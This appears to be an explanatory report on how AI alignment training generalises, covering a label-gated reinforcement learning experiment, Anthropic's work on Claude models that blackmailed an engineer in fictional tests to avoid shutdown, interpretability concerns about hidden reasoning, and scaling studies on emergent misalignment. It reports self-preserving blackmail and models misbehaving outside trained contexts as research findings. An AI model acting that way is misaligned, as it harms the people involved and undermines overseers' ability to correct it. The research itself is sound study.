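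The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Averaged over five runs, accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Under label B, accuracy on the same questions fell from 0.40 to 0. Training only on label B had the reverse effect.

A small calculation shows why. Let w be the chance that the model answers as Alice, and suppose that each character is right 60% of the time when it doesn't refuse. Then

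accuracy under label A = 0.6 × w

accuracy under label B = 0.6 × (1 − w)

Training on label A rewards only the first quantity, so w rises from 0.5 towards 1. Accuracy under label A rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and accuracy under label B falls from 0.3 to 0. Barzdukas and colleagues found the same rise from 0.30 to 0.60 in a preliminary check, when the model drew its answers at random according to their probabilities. The main results started at 0.40 because the model always gave its most likely answer, which magnifies small imbalances between the characters.

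The model didn't forget any science. Training changed which character it played, and Alice refuses under label B.

The researchers repeated the experiment with models of 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 27 billion parameters, and accuracy under the other label fell to zero in every run. The same happened when they replaced the labels with two tasks, reading comprehension and science questions.

Fine-tuning taught every model the same gate before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment doesn't show that larger networks learn bad gates on their own. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like this one. But the experiment does show that a network can confine a behaviour to one context almost perfectly and still be wrong, if the context is irrelevant. The reward under label A gave the model no incentive to answer under label B, and neither did having 27 times as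 many parameters.

### Good behaviour tied to conversation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem in ordinary training. In tests with fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, so good behaviour had become partly tied to conversation, while the tests had the model acting on its own with tools.

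In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was called something other than Claude.

The obvious remedy was to train on dilemmas like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues compared this with training on conversations in which the model advises a person facing a dilemma. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

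| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, model also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Test-like dilemmas, model also reasons about its values | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

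Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, although in the advice data the model only gave advice and never faced a dilemma itself. The advice data also gave the best results on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas lowered misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits.

Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the controlled one.

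The content of the answers in the advice data seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of situation, so more variety alone doesn't explain the data's success. To make the data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. With the test-like dilemmas, too, training on answers that included reasons worked much better.

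Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly in a separate experiment. They took simple safety-training conversations, left the user's messages unchanged, and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the request, along with longer and more varied background instructions. The model still improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas. These additions varied something that had stayed fixed during training, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The effect was much smaller than in CoinRun, but the added tools made the conversations look only slightly more like the tests, and the model never had to act on its own.

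Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained on these documents still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so what they had learned depended partly on the wording of the question.

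### A less hopeful assessment

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey judged that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This overall judgement does not come from an experiment, but it draws on experience with newer models than the ones Kutasov and colleagues studied. It suggests that their successes, measured mainly on a few kinds of dilemma, may not be typical.

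Lindsey also explains why a wrong gate can be hard to find. To investigate misbehaviour, researchers often need to know which features of the context drove the model's decision. They could once learn a good deal about this from the reasoning a model wrote out before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to examine the network's internal signals, as others did with the coin and cheese agents.

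### Larger models compared with smaller ones

Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods work at different scales, and Yang and colleagues used a single model. Other researchers have compared models of different sizes on related failures, and the larger models did better in some cases and worse in others.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) shows the clearest gain from size. It tests whether models turn down coding requests that are impossible in theory, even though writing the code is nearly always the right response to a programmer. Models with up to 7 billion parameters failed on 84% of these requests, those with 14 to 32 billion on 49%, and those with at least 80 billion on 32%.

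Size helped less when the problem was harder to spot. For requests involving plausible but non-existent things, such as made-up software packages, the failure rate fell only from 88% to 61%. On the two most plausible kinds of made-up package, the largest models still failed 85% of the time. A larger model may be better at applying the condition "only if this is possible" when it can work out whether it is, but an invented package name can look normal.

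Factors other than size may explain some of the gain. The best comparison is between two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The larger one failed on 26% of the impossible requests and the smaller one on 30%, a much narrower gap than the one between the size groups. On the plausible requests they were almost equal, at 80% and 79%.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, found that the improvement with size can reverse. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were generally better at declining to answer, up to 14 billion parameters. But the 32-billion-parameter version made up answers much more often, as did the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In some cases these models did worse than the smallest ones in their families. Extra training in a specialised field had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 declined more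 often than the original, while specialised versions of Mistral made up answers more often.

Larger models were more prone to a third kind of failure. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured this in 12 models. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 after fine-tuning on code and 0.90 after fine-tuning on medical examples. Models with more than 200 billion parameters consistently showed the effect, and those with fewer than 70 billion did not.

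Here the larger models were worse at keeping a learned behaviour in the context where they had learned it. They may have drawn a more general lesson from the same examples, which would be an advantage if the lesson were good. Lindsey worries about the opposite problem, that good behaviour doesn't spread far enough. The paper treats size as the main predictor of emergent misalignment, but that conclusion is tentative because it rests on only 12 models, and models of different sizes often differ in other ways.

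Some remedies carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. A developer could therefore test some remedies on a small model first. But the larger models also received the corrective training, so their improvement isn't evidence that size alone would have fixed the problems.
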